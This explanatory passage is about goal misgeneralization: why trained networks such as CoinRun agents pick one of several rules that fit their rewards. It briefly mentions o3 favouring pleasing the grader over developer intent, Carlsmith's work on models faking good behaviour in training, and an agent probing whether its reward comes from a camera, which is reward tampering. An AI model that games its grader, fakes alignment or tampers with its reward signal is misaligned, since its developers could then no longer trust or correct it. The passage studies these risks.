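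The method requires developers to know which trait they don't want. The coin's position in CoinRun was easy to overlook, and developers can't write an instruction against a rule they haven't thought of. It also leaves the training answers unchanged, whereas moving the coin changes the data so that the wrong rule no longer fits.

Højmark and colleagues measured a choice of this kind in o3, between following the developers and pleasing the grader, but did not try to correct it.

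It is uncertain how much the older work on extractable cues explains such results. A classifier can detect a word or a rating in a prompt, but an aim such as pleasing the grader affects behaviour across many tasks, and training may not select it in the same way. Some researchers who study how language models generalise avoid the term "inductive bias" here, because in machine learning it usually refers to something much more basic than a tendency to follow a developer's intentions.

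### Why one rule wins

The most common explanation is that training favours simple rules. The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives a geometrical reason why gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights, might lead to simple goals. Imagine a network with only three weights. The settings that produce a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one weight, and a line if it fixes two. A search that wanders through the space of settings is more likely to hit a surface than a line. The post suggests that going to the end of the level fixes fewer weights than going for the coin, but it does not test this.

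In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses two other reasons. One is that a simpler rule leaves more weights free for other work that earns reward. The other is that work by Chris Mingard gives some evidence that networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions, in which case the bias would exist before training begins. Goldblum and colleagues' finding about untrained language models also supports this.

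Carlsmith warns against calling a rule simple merely because training was likely to select it. If we say that the network learned to move right because moving right is simpler, we need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on what the network learned. Langosco and colleagues say only that moving right appears easier to learn. Lovering's measure meets this requirement better because it comes from a separate classifier for each feature.

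A bias towards simplicity, even if it exists, may have little effect on which of two goals a large model learns. Like the agent that managed a company's computers, such a model represents both goals anyway, so the only difference is which one it pursues. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts it could pursue. Each can be labelled with 50 bits, so if each bit takes one weight, pursuing a simpler goal saves about 50 weights out of a trillion.

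Whether 50 is a small number depends on how the bias works. If simplicity matters because it frees weights for other uses, a saving of one part in twenty billion is negligible. But under a simplicity prior, 50 extra bits would make the odds against a goal about a quadrillion to 1. Nobody knows which is closer to what gradient descent does in a large model.

Architecture also affects which rule a model learns. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) trained three kinds of network to turn one sequence into another, using data that fitted several rules. For example, a network trained on a single example, in which three *a*'s become three *b*'s, could learn to write one *b* for each *a*, or to write three *b*'s whatever the input. The three architectures had strikingly different preferences, though nobody had deliberately built these in. A learner was more likely to follow the rule with the shorter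 description length, measured for that learner. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) trained two architectures on languages that differ in how well the last few words predict the next, but it tested which languages are easy to learn rather than which rule a model learns when two fit.

Another possibility is that the network tends to keep whichever rule it learns first. Once moving right earns the full reward, training has nothing left to correct, and the network may never learn about the coin. Lovering and colleagues cite work showing that networks learn easy examples before hard ones. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) cites similar work on the order in which networks learn features, and studies how they trade off a feature's reliability against how easy it is to extract. In a tree-cutting game described in the post on goal misgeneralization,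 agents first cut every tree they could, and only later learned to leave a few standing so that more would grow. Training could correct the greedy cutting because it earned less reward in the long run, whereas moving right in CoinRun already earned the full reward.

Most of this evidence fits both explanations, because networks usually learn simple rules first. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could first teach a network the more complex of two rules, then continue training on data that both rules fit equally well. If the network kept the complex rule, that would favour order of learning, whereas switching to the simple one would favour a general preference for simplicity.

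The evidence that pretraining matters is more direct. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that had been pretrained on different amounts of text. The fine-tuning sentences fitted both a rule of grammar and a superficial rule. Only versions pretrained on a great deal of text came to prefer the grammatical rule. The researchers first checked that a model could represent both features, since otherwise its choice would not be evidence of a preference. Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers might choose pretraining data to make the intended features easier to extract.

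Pretraining can't explain the CoinRun result, because those networks were trained from scratch. But people's own earlier experience, which is like pretraining, may explain why they find the result so odd. A host of Hear This Idea remarked that someone who has played other video games will guess that a shiny, round, yellow thing is a coin. The networks had no such experience to make them favor a coin over the right-hand end of a level.

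### Trying both goals

Michael Cohen, whose argument about the camera also depended on two models that fit the same rewards, thinks a capable agent should not settle on either goal. If it reaches a level where the two goals call for different actions, it should try the one it finds more plausible and change its behaviour at once if no reward follows. Such a test is nearly always worth running when it takes as little effort as jumping for a coin.

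The CoinRun network could not have done this. Its weights did not change during the test, so it could not learn from a missing reward. It also had no memory of earlier moments and saw only the current picture. Even if it had gone for the coin once and received the 10 points, it would have played the next level the same way as before.

Many deployed systems also receive no reward. Cohen noted that ChatGPT's users had no way to enter rewards during use, and that the developers' rewards came during training. He expects agents that receive no reward while they work to be less useful, but a language model can often ask what its user wants. If a request fits two aims, one question may distinguish them as well as a reward would, provided the model detects the ambiguity.

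*CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, and reports that it generalised to the intended goal. The agent could learn from these levels that the coin was no longer always at the right-hand end, but not which of the two its designers had meant as the goal, so something in the method must have favoured the coin.

Cohen's remedy also has a drawback. An agent that readily tests whether the coin or the right-hand end earns the reward has the habits it would need to test whether the reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Its designers would want it to run the first test but not the second.
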